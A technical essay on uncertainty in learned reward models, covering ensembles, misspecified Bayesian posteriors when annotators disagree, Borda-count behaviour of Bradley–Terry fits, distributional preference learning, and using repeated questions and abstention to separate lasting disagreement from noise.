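An example from Asghari and colleagues shows how much the 100 versions of the network can differ before training on any choices. The prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. With the network's initial weights, the versions differed least over the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most over "positive" and "Neutral". This variation came entirely from applying random networks to Gemma's representations of the answers, yet the pair with the most variation was a sensible one to ask about.

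Another way to keep the versions apart is to add a penalty that pulls each one back towards its own random starting weights. The ensemble of small networks in *RewardUQ* has such a penalty, (λ/d)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ holds the starting weights and d is the number of weights. The last column of the table uses a similar pull, with starting values drawn from the prior. All the versions learn from the same choices, so if people happen to choose A unusually often, every version shifts in the same direction and the spread does not reflect it. The versions differ only because of their starting values, whose influence shrinks as 1/n, while the posterior's width shrinks as 1/√n. After 10,000 comparisons, the spread in the gap between A and B is about sixty times too small. Training each version on a different random resample of the choices, as some reward ensembles do, restores some of the missing variation.

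*RewardUQ* adds the penalty to the average loss per comparison, rather than to the total loss as in the table, so the penalty keeps the same relative weight as the dataset grows. At the minimum of this loss, the spread levels off above zero. In a one-weight version with λ = 0.1 and 0.197 of information per comparison, half the original spread would remain however much data was added. *RewardUQ* makes only one pass over the data, so its ensembles may not reach the minimum of this loss.

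### Ensembles

An ordinary ensemble repeats the same training with different random seeds, which can change the starting weights and the order of the data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models this way, with the same data and settings. Each was a linear function on top of a frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The models scored responses from RewardBench, a standard test set, on a scale from 1 to 20. For each input, the researchers computed the variance across the ten models of the accepted response's score and of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores.

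| RewardBench category | Median variance of the score | Median variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means that scores from identically trained models have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the models can still agree on the gap between two responses. For example, one model might score the responses 12 and 9 while another scores them 15 and 12. Each response's score differs by 3 points between the models, but the gap is the same in both. If the models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the gap would be twice that of a single score. It is actually much smaller, which suggests that most of the variation in scores is an offset that the two responses share.

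A plausible reason is that the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between the representations of compared responses, so plain gradient descent moves the weights only in directions in which those responses differ. Any part of the starting weights that acts on what the two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, stays at its random initial value, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change it. *RewardUQ* adds a term that pulls rewards towards zero because the resulting offsets would otherwise inflate the standard deviation.

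The gaps varied somewhat, especially in chat. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the variation between reward models partly to limited data and partly to randomness in training. They also mention diversity of opinion, but only where people or AI systems give absolute scores. Their ten models learned from the same data, so differences between annotators cannot explain why one model differs from another.

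### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* tested four designs side by side:

- 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- 8 separate LoRA adapters
- a model fine-tuned directly on preferences, with 20 random patterns of disabled units
- the linear Laplace version

The base models were Qwen 3, a general-purpose family with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a Skywork family already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and the disabled-unit design were used only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required. The three training sets had about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and the final test was RewardBench.

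The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 2 of them confidently. Its score is 40/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 2/(20 + 0.2 × 80), or 0.42. A wide interval is useful under this score if it flags a likely mistake. The annotator's recorded choice counts as the correct answer, even if other annotators would have chosen differently.

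The linear Laplace version scored best in most settings but scored below the small networks on UltraFeedback, the smallest training set. The choice of base model mattered more than the method, especially for designs that kept the base model frozen. Those designs did much better with Skywork than with Qwen. Gains also shrank as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Predicted probabilities were reasonably accurate throughout, with an average calibration error typically below 0.10.

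Interval widths are not directly comparable between methods, because *RewardUQ* sets each interval to the predicted reward plus or minus 0.5 standard deviations for the linear version, but 2 for the small networks and the disabled-unit design. Separate intervals can also leave out information about the difference between two rewards. In the example with four rewards, an exact learner eventually determines that A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but the standard deviation of each reward remains about 0.71. Intervals of plus or minus two standard deviations would overlap, so the comparison would count as unconfident.

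*RewardUQ* is explicit about what its spread is supposed to mean. It divides the variance of a choice Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The first part comes from not knowing the weights, and the second is the randomness that would remain if the learner knew them. *RewardUQ* assumes a fixed reward function and puts all the randomness of choices into the Bradley–Terry model's coin flip. On that assumption, any spread in the rewards is purely epistemic.

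This defines what the spread means. If two groups of annotators want different things, the model has no separate term for their disagreement, so it treats it as noise. Some researchers instead let the reward itself vary randomly from one judgement to the next. *RewardUQ* notes that this adds variation that is not epistemic, so more data need not remove it.

### Spread against dataset size

If an approximation behaves like the posterior, quadrupling the data should roughly halve the spread of anything the data identify. The clearest tests come from small image classifiers. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) trained ten identical networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the dataset grew when there were a thousand images or more, but rose with more data below that. A learner with very few images could therefore look more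 certain than one with several hundred, and the paper concludes that uncertainty estimates from so little data are uninformative.

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports a similar failure, again in fairly simple networks. Uncertainty did not fall steadily as the training data increased, and it collapsed as the networks became more complex, when one would expect it to rise. A modified loss function restored both expected patterns, so the fault lay in the training method and not in the data. The paper leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

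The spread of an ensemble's predictions can also shrink when the data stay the same. If each member is itself the average of ten independently trained networks, the variance between members is a tenth of what it would be with single networks. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates this with networks fitted to only four data points, where the spread fell even far from the data. Wide single networks showed a similar pattern, possibly because they act like averages of many smaller ones. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that the members of ensembles for graph-structured data converge on nearly the same predictions, and that they continued to agree when the test data shifted and their errors grew.

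The amount of data is not always the main influence on spread. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the variation caused by randomness in training from the variation caused by which examples are in the dataset. Randomness in training contributed more in its experiments, which include a set of 120,000 news articles. The paper therefore suggests that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty in the final prediction more effectively than collecting more data.

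Language models provide less direct evidence. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on nested training sets of increasing size. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than a single fitted model when data were scarce, but all the methods converged to similar performance as the data grew. This would be expected if their posteriors were narrowing, since averaging over a narrow distribution gives almost the same prediction as its centre, but the result measures performance rather than spread. Asghari and colleagues also report performance for reward models, plotting the win rate of the trained model's responses against the number of choices. The three training sets in *RewardUQ* differ in source as well as size, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of more data.

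None of this contradicts the consistency theorems, which describe the exact posterior of a fixed model. An approximation can narrow at a different rate, or stop narrowing, if it has a different objective or its training stops early.

### Why the leftover spread is not a set of values

Suppose an ensemble of reward models is trained on choices from a population in which 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B. Every model is trained on the choices of both groups, so a model that scores B higher does not represent the 40%. It scores B higher because of its starting weights or the order of its training data. Retraining with new seeds could make a different model score B higher, or none, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

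The same reasoning applies to the prior precision λ. *RewardUQ* tuned λ for its linear version separately for each base model, and the best values ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. Across that range, the standard deviation changes tenfold in directions that the comparisons never test. Architecture matters too, since a wider network can produce less spread from the same choices.

People's choices affect how much spread there is in an ensemble, and its members may generalise from those choices in different ways. One member might favour brevity and another detail, and both might be reasonable standards for judging an answer. But the case for admitting both would have to rest on reasons for valuing brevity and detail, because whether a random seed happened to produce a standard has no bearing on its legitimacy.

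A researcher can check for such artefacts by keeping the choices fixed and changing the seeds, λ or the width of the network. If the spread of a reward gap changes substantially, it depends partly on those settings. A stable spread would be better evidence of how much uncertainty the choices leave, though that uncertainty would still be about one reward function. Ten models can converge on the same compromise between two groups, so little or no spread is not evidence that people agree.

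## What does the posterior settle on when people disagree?

When a learner fits one reward function to the choices of people who disagree, the posterior still narrows around the reward whose predictions are closest to the overall pattern of choices. That reward may not describe anybody. In the population where 60% of people have a gap of +2 between A and B and 40% have a gap of −2, the learner becomes almost certain that the gap is 0.31.

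### Concentration without a true reward

The posterior does not need a true reward function in order to narrow. The log odds keep moving towards whichever candidate predicts the real choices better, even if every candidate predicts them badly. Let P₀ be the real distribution of choices and P_r the distribution that a reward function r predicts. The best-fitting reward is

r° = the r that minimises KL(P₀ ‖ P_r).

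If the model contains an identifiable true reward function, the minimum is zero and r° is that function. Otherwise r° is only the least bad candidate.

Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several points if it is wrong. The set depends on the true distribution of the data, the model and which values the prior allows. In this population, a learner whose prior rules out every gap below 1 would settle on 1, because it is the allowed value closest to 0.31.

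Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version that also covers models with infinitely many parameters and gives a rate. If P* is the distribution in the model closest to P₀, then for a large enough constant M

P(distance from P* ≥ Mεₙ | Dₙ) → 0,

where εₙ shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The prior has to put enough probability close to P*, and the model cannot be too complex. The theorem does not require P₀ to be in the model.

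The same result applies to reward learners that estimate how a user trades off several goals. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer from pairwise choices the weight a user gives to each of several reward dimensions. Their posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest expected prediction loss. These are the user's actual weights only if the user chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

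### A gap that nobody holds

If each comparison comes from a randomly chosen person, A wins with probability

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.576.

A Bradley–Terry gap of log(0.576/0.424) = 0.31 predicts this share. Each comparison provides 0.576 × 0.424 = 0.244 units of information, so after 10,000 comparisons the posterior standard deviation is 0.02. The learner is 95% sure the gap lies between about 0.27 and 0.35. The nearest gap anyone holds is +2, more than 80 standard deviations away.

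If everyone mildly preferred A, with a gap of 0.31, the distribution of choices would be the same, and so would the posterior. If the two groups were equal in size, the posterior would settle on a gap of 0, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

The fitted gap also differs from the average gap, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. The difference can be much larger. If the groups felt more strongly, with gaps of +10 and −10, the average would rise to 2, but the fitted gap would rise only to 0.41. People with a gap of 2 already choose their preferred option 88% of the time, so stronger feelings can barely change their choices.

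With only one pair, the fitted model predicts the pooled choices perfectly, but its errors become visible when there are more options. Suppose we add an option C, and the majority values A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, while the minority values them at −2, 0 and 2. A then beats B 57.6% of the time, and B beats C 57.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that A beats C 64.9% of the time. A actually beats C 59.6% of the time, so no single reward function fits all three pairs.

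The learner's compromise depends on which pairs people compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pooled preferences to the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fitted gap between A and B can therefore change even when nobody's opinion of either does. It is 0.31 if people compare only A with B and B with C, 0.23 if they compare all three pairs equally often, and approaches 0.20 if nearly all comparisons are between A and C.

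A good fit is not evidence that anyone holds the fitted reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right whenever the preferred and rejected responses come from two independent sources, for example when a dataset builder uses one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The reward then describes the generators, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the good generator's probability of producing a response and the bad generator's.

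### Why credible intervals lose their coverage

A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Under a correct model that satisfies the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, such an interval also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that this second property generally fails when the model is wrong. For large n the posterior is still approximately normal,

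p(r | Dₙ) ≈ Normal(r̂ₙ, V⁻¹ / n),

where r̂ₙ is the maximum likelihood estimate and V measures how sharply the divergence rises around r°. But if researchers repeated the study many times, the variance of r̂ₙ would be

V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n,

where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. Under a correct model J equals V, so the two variances agree. Under a wrong model the posterior has the right centre but can have the wrong width.

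In one example, a statistician estimates a mean by assuming the data are normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the 95% credible interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean almost every time.

The coverage of a reward learner's interval depends on how many people supplied the comparisons. If 10,000 different people each make one comparison, the 95% interval, here 0.27 to 0.35, contains 0.31 in about 95% of repeated studies. If 100 people each make 100 comparisons, the learner still multiplies 10,000 likelihood factors, so its posterior is just as narrow. But the estimate now depends heavily on how many of the 100 people belong to each group. Across repeated studies, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.15, more than seven times the posterior's, and the 95% interval contains 0.31 only about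 a fifth of the time.

Shen and colleagues instead fit a separate posterior for each persona, meaning one person or a group with shared preferences. When they simulated choices from their own model and prior, their 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Pooling people who disagree breaks the assumption behind those figures. Even when the pooled interval covers 0.31 at its stated rate, it does not cover any individual's gap.

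### Two hypotheses and an even split

If the learner considers only a few hypotheses, its confidence can depend on chance as well as being misdirected. Suppose the earlier learner, which allows only gaps of +2 and −2 and starts with even odds, faces a population in which half the people have each gap. Each choice is then equally likely to move the log odds up or down by 2.

Both hypotheses fit the choices equally badly, so the log odds have no tendency to move in either direction, but they still vary at random. After 100 choices they are on average about 16 away from zero, and a distance of 4.6 is enough to give one hypothesis 99% probability. At that point the learner gives one hypothesis more than 99% probability in about 76% of runs, and which one is random. After 10,000 choices this happens in almost 98% of runs.

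The learner never settles for good, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. With enough data, the learner would swing between near-certainty in +2 and near-certainty in −2, at longer and longer intervals. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior does not converge to any limiting distribution. A blog note, *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020), calls the coin-flip behaviour "Berk's paradox". QuantEcon's economics lecture *Incorrect Models* describes a related case in which a worker believes that one of two wage distributions was selected at the start, when in fact the selection is made afresh every period.

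Biologists ran into this problem when they used Bayesian methods to choose between evolutionary trees and got suspiciously high probabilities from large datasets. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, attribute this to comparing models that are all wrong. If the models are equally wrong, Bayesian selection tends to support one fully and reject the others. If one is slightly less wrong, the method eventually selects it, but may become overconfident long before it becomes reliable.

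When people split 51% to 49%, the two-hypothesis learner can take a long time to favour the majority's gap reliably. After 100 choices, it puts more than 99% probability on one gap in about 77% of runs, and in 42% of those runs that gap is the minority's. The chance of favouring the minority's gap falls to 5% only after roughly 12,000 choices.

A learner that allows every possible gap avoids the random walk because its posterior narrows around 0, which correctly predicts the pooled choices. But a researcher might well give a learner a short list of value systems to find out which one a population holds. If the population is divided among them, the posterior may put nearly all its probability on one system, and if the study is repeated, the probability may concentrate on a different one.

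### A hidden vote

With many options, the best-fitting reward ranks them in a way that is simple to describe. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. When a dataset pools many people's choices anonymously, each person's identity is hidden context. In the paper's model, each option's utility depends on this context, and people pick the option with the higher utility.

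The fitted reward provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score that here equals the average probability that an option beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, a reward function that can take any form, and a penalty on large rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, sharpen the result by showing that the fitted rewards are the ones whose predicted average win rates equal the real ones, apart from a correction for the penalty.

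An option's Borda count depends on which other options are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and everyone always picks what they prefer. The fitted reward ranks A first. Now add B′, a copy of B with one clumsy sentence, which everyone ranks just below B. A beats both B and B′ 60% of the time. But B beats A 40% of the time and B′ every time, for an average of 70%, so the fitted reward now ranks B first.

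If the majority falsely claimed to prefer B′ to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is also sensitive to near-duplicates when people's choices are randomly inconsistent, and they propose giving less weight to options that resemble others. They tested both methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the weighted method's.

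The fitted reward can also fail to reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students in the United States on applying to college. Low-income students need to know about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme, but most users come from richer families and would rather read something else. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2. But users prefer the alternative in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks the information lower.

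Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover annotators' mean reward from pairwise choices alone. Even with only two annotators, two options and unlimited data, any algorithm's estimate can be arbitrarily far from the mean. If one annotator is indifferent and the other prefers B by 10, A wins about 25% of comparisons. If the other prefers B by 100, A still wins about 25%, but A's mean reward minus B's changes from −5 to −50. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that choices can fail to determine even how options rank by average utility.

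### One person with two tastes, or two people

An experiment in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) shows how much it matters whether a mixed pattern of choices comes from one person. The paper starts from the result that, for a single annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the fitted reward is proportional to a probability distribution over responses, which the paper calls the annotator's implicit preference distribution.

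In one simulation, an annotator chose between points on a line from −10 to 10. The preference distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a broader one at 2.5 with 60%. After training on 32,768 comparisons, a small neural network recovered both peaks.

Now suppose the peaks belong to two people. The person whose peak is at −2.5 makes 40% of the choices, and the person whose peak is at 2.5 makes 60%. The single annotator would choose −2.5 over 0 about 98% of the time. With two annotators, 0 wins 60% of the time, because the second person picks the option closer to their own peak. The Borda count then ranks 0 above −2.5, and the highest-ranked point is near 1.3, where neither person's distribution peaks.

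Dumoulin and colleagues use the term "annotator misspecification" for a mismatch between how annotators are assumed to choose and how they actually choose. They present cases in which this mismatch produces badly adapted models, and conclude that learning from pairwise preferences could work poorly when annotators hold diverse viewpoints. *Mission Impossible*, a paper on moral alignment, argues that a pooled policy can be misaligned with every group when disagreement is strong.

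### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that keeps some of the variation. Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and variance σ² for each response, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed grid of rewards.

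Siththaranjan and colleagues intend this spread to represent how a response's value varies with the hidden context, not epistemic uncertainty, and they note that it need not shrink to a point even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes the method as preserving "uncertainty and heterogeneity", which is accurate only if "uncertainty" means variation in the hidden context.

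The first test used invented options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 was always worth a, and one at 0.8 or above was worth either 2a or nothing, with equal chance. Every option's average value was therefore a, so option 1 was the best on average. But its Borda count was only 0.55, the same as option 0.45's. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count closely, while the distributional model correctly gave high variance to the options above 0.8.

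Siththaranjan and colleagues then used HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of it for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include which criterion they had used. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in rewards that the responses explain. In the normal version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected that information was missing.

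The spread also helped in resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of such prompts. The grid version did so for 32.1% when it ranked answers in the ordinary way, but for only 13.4% when it scored each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution. Scoring this way did not reduce its accuracy in judging helpfulness.

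The experiment pooled two sets of labelling instructions, though, and did not test disagreement between people who had the same instructions. Random inconsistency also counts as hidden context, which may partly explain why r² was below 1 even for a single instruction. A wide distribution therefore shows that something varies, but not what. Saravanan and colleagues study the separate question of whether the data could reveal subgroups.

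### Low overall error can hide large errors

A model fitted to pooled preferences can be accurate overall but inaccurate for every subgroup. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (ICML 2026) simulated two subgroups with opposed preferences over five attributes. The fitted model gave almost no weight to any attribute because the subgroups' preferences cancelled out. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. If these are errors in predicted choice probabilities, the model was typically off by about 9 percentage points overall and 25 within a subgroup.

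The ratio of within-group to overall error also grew with the distance between the groups, from 1.08 when they were alike to 4.32 at the greatest distance tested. The paper recommends that researchers report subgroup composition, posteriors within each subgroup, the size of the identification gap, and how sensitive the results are to the assumed mixture of groups.

These results come from a small simulation built to contain strong conflict, so they show what can happen but not how often. The population with gaps of +2 and −2 is even more extreme. With unlimited data, its overall error goes to zero, but the squared error in predicted choice probabilities is 0.09 for the majority and 0.21 for the minority. *MixDPO* (2026) reports a related problem in evaluation, where overall scores can hide differences between subgroups because they give the most weight to the most frequent comparisons.

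### When the average is the target

For some purposes, a developer whose single model has to serve everyone is right to want a compromise. If the aim is to predict how often a randomly chosen person will pick A, 57.6% is the correct answer, and a narrow posterior around it is justified. A wrong model can also estimate the quantity of interest correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression model that wrongly assumes normal errors can still recover the curve it was meant to estimate.

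Maximising average welfare also requires that the people in the data represent those whom the decision affects, that their utilities be comparable, and that the pooled choices rank options in the same order as average utility does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rankings match if hidden context adds independent random variation to each option's utility, with the same distribution for every option and a mild condition on its shape. Disagreement over values often violates independence, because someone who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, conclude that it is unclear whether standard methods satisfy users even on average.

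A compromise also requires a rule. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) first estimates each party's preferences separately, then applies an explicit rule, such as maximising total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off party. Suppose each group's reward is 1 for its preferred option and −1 for the other. Maximising total welfare means always choosing A, because more people prefer it, whereas maximising the welfare of the worst-off group means tossing a coin. If a learner reports only a gap of 0.31, there isn't enough information to apply the second rule.

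A chatbot can often give different people different answers, unlike a shared bedroom window, which can have only one position at a time. *Position: Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that pooled training serves an average user "who may not exist". If 60% of people prefer answer style A and the rest prefer B, giving everyone A satisfies 60% of them, while letting each person choose could satisfy nearly everyone.

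## Can preference data tell lasting disagreement from noise?

Anonymous choices between two options cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from noise, however many a learner collects. Asking some people the same question twice can distinguish them, provided they answer afresh the second time. Letting people decline to choose shows how many of the recorded choices expressed no preference, which is a separate question. Most of these results come from Saravanan and colleagues, who study what different ways of collecting choices can reveal before anyone fits a reward model to the data.

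### Three quantities for one question

Take a single question, whether A or B is better. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, a person has one of three responses on any given occasion: A, B, or neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals, abstentions and incomparability. The response can change from one occasion to the next, but each person's probabilities stay fixed. Write m for a person's probability of responding A minus their probability of responding B, and a for their probability of responding "neither". Then, across the population,

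μ = the average of m,
τ = the variance of m,
α = the average of a.

The average direction μ runs from −1, when everyone always prefers B, to 1, when everyone always prefers A. Persistent disagreement τ runs from 0, when everyone has the same m, to 1, when half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B. The quantity α is the share of responses that express no preference.

In the population where 60% of people have a gap of +2 and 40% have a gap of −2, everyone has a preference, so α is 0. The majority's m is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 and the minority's is −0.76, which gives μ = 0.15 and τ = 0.56. Random inconsistency averages out of m, but it still affects τ. With the same split but gaps of +0.5 and −0.5, τ would be 0.06. A low τ can therefore mean that few people disagree, or that the people who disagree choose erratically.

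### What anonymous choices leave open

Many interfaces accept only A or B. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference then choose as if by tossing a fair coin. An anonymous choice is A with probability (1 + μ)/2, and neither τ nor α appears in that formula. Unlimited anonymous choices therefore fix μ, but they only limit the other two quantities:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

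The limit on α holds because responses of "neither" add nothing to μ, so the remaining 1 − α of the responses must produce all of it. The limit on τ holds because m² is at most 1 − a for each person, so the average of m², which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 − α. Every combination within these limits is possible. For each one, Saravanan and colleagues show how to construct a population that produces exactly the same anonymous choices.

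The possibilities are widest when μ is 0 and the choices look like tosses of a fair coin. Three very different populations produce that pattern:

- Everyone gives a definite answer each time, but it is A half the time and B half the time (τ = 0, α = 0).
- Half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B (τ = 1, α = 0).
- Nobody can say which is better, and everyone picks at random because the interface insists on an answer (τ = 0, α = 1).

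A developer would want to average out the noise in the first population, give people different answers in the second, and ask a better question in the third. But any test that uses only anonymous choices to distinguish two of these populations will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, at any sample size.

In the 60/40 population, anonymous choices are consistent with any α up to 0.85 and any τ up to 0.98. Within those limits, a Bayesian learner's beliefs about α and τ would depend on its prior, no matter how many choices it saw.

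Assuming that undecided people choose as if by a fair coin makes the problem easier. If they favour one of the options, the choices do not even determine μ. Suppose nobody prefers either answer, but A is longer and people who can't decide click on the longer answer 57.6% of the time. Their choices match those of the 60/40 population, although μ is 0. Shuffling the answers' positions on the screen would cancel out a habit of clicking on the left, but not a habit of clicking on the longer answer.

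### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Two randomly chosen people asked the same question disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One person asked it twice gives different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The gap is τ/2, so asking people twice identifies τ. One person's two answers match more often because they come from the same m, and the difference grows with the variation in m between people.

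In the 60/40 population, two different people disagree 48.8% of the time, while one person asked twice gives different answers 21.0% of the time. The difference of 27.8 percentage points implies that τ is 0.56. If everyone instead had a gap of 0.31, the anonymous choices would be the same, but both rates would be 48.8% and τ would be 0.

If people can abstain, the data identify α, the share who abstain, and μ, the share of A answers minus the share of B answers. The data do not identify τ, because a single answer from each person cannot show whether the same people would choose A again.

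The table compares four populations that are identical in anonymous choices between A and B.

| Population | People choose A | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% have a gap of +2, 40% a gap of −2 | 57.6% | 48.8% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Everyone has a gap of 0.31 | 57.6% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 0% |
| 37% always prefer A, 21% always prefer B, 42% have no preference | 57.6% | 48.8% | 21.0% | 42% |
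| 15% always prefer A, 85% have no preference | 57.6% | 48.8% | 42.4% | 85% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and an abstain button together identify μ, τ and α, and that neither is enough on its own. Repeats alone cannot separate the population in the top row from the one where 42% have no preference, and an abstain button alone cannot separate the 60/40 population from the uniform one.

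Disagreement between people therefore appears in τ, while unresolved conflict within a person can appear in α only if the person may decline to choose. If a conflicted person has to choose and does so at random, their answers to repeated questions look just like those of someone whose choices are noisy.

A single abstain button still mixes ties with incomparability. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" show how often people choose each, assuming that they use the buttons as intended. Asking the same question again adds more information. If 20% of people abstain each time, they may be the same people, in which case 20% abstain twice. Or everyone may abstain at random one time in five, in which case only 4% abstain twice. Repeated abstentions by the same people would suggest a lasting inner conflict more than passing hesitation.

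Recording abstentions helps only if the training method can use them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, and *TODO* (2024) points out that its standard loss cannot handle ties.

### How many answers the repairs need

Saravanan and colleagues also work out how much data is enough for a practical decision. Suppose a developer sets a threshold for τ and another for α, and uses them to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask a better question. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any question's τ or α and the corresponding threshold. To make the right decision on all Q questions with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to collect, for each question,

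- (128/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) anonymous choices,
- (32/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) pairs of repeated answers,
- (2/Γ²) log(6Q/δ) answers with abstention allowed.

Abstentions require the least data because they show α directly, whereas the estimate of τ combines repeated answers with an estimate of μ. Halving Γ quadruples all three numbers.

These bounds are cautious. For 360 questions, Γ = 0.13 and a 5% risk of any error, they require about 81,000 anonymous choices, 20,000 repeat pairs and 1,300 answers with abstention for every question. An easier problem, such as telling the 60/40 population from the uniform one, needs much less data. If researchers ask 100 people the same question twice, about 21 will contradict themselves in the 60/40 population and about 49 in the uniform one, and chance will seldom change either number by more than 10.

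The simplest estimate of τ is also biased when there are too few anonymous choices. On average, it is too low by (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of anonymous choices, or about 0.10 for ten choices from the 60/40 population. Saravanan and colleagues give a corrected version without this bias.

The main test used 360 invented questions in three equal groups. In the first group, τ and α were both 0.02, so there was little disagreement and few abstentions. The second group had a τ of 0.35 and the third an α of 0.35, with the other value kept at 0.02. Both thresholds were 0.15, and all three groups had the same set of μ values. Each question got 512 anonymous choices, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of answers with an option to abstain. The rule that used only anonymous choices always averaged out the disagreement, which was right for a third of the questions. Rules that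 used only repeats or only abstentions could identify at most two of the groups, while a rule that used both could identify all three, though not perfectly. Even with 64 pairs, the standard error of the estimate of τ is about 0.12, close to the 0.13 gap between the low value of τ and its threshold.

Their experiments used only simulated populations, built directly from the constructions in the proofs. The results therefore confirm the algebra and show roughly how quickly the estimates improve, but they provide no evidence about whether people's repeated answers behave as the model assumes.

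### Hidden types and choices among three options

Anonymous comparisons can be used to estimate the probability that one response beats another, for each prompt and pair that people compared. Pukdee and colleagues call this the conditional preference distribution. A learner can estimate it by dividing the number of times y beat y′ by the number of times people compared them, without assuming that any reward function exists. For A against B, the probability is (1 + μ)/2. The distribution does not include who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without this information, DPO cannot in general find the model that maximises users' average reward.

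Preferences across several pairs can together give some evidence of disagreement. With the earlier option C, which the majority values at −2 and the minority at 2, no single Bradley–Terry reward fits all three pairs. So if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, they cannot all have the same reward function. This conclusion depends on that assumption. Saravanan and colleagues put no restriction on how a person's answers to different questions relate, so in their model a population of identical people could produce any set of percentages.
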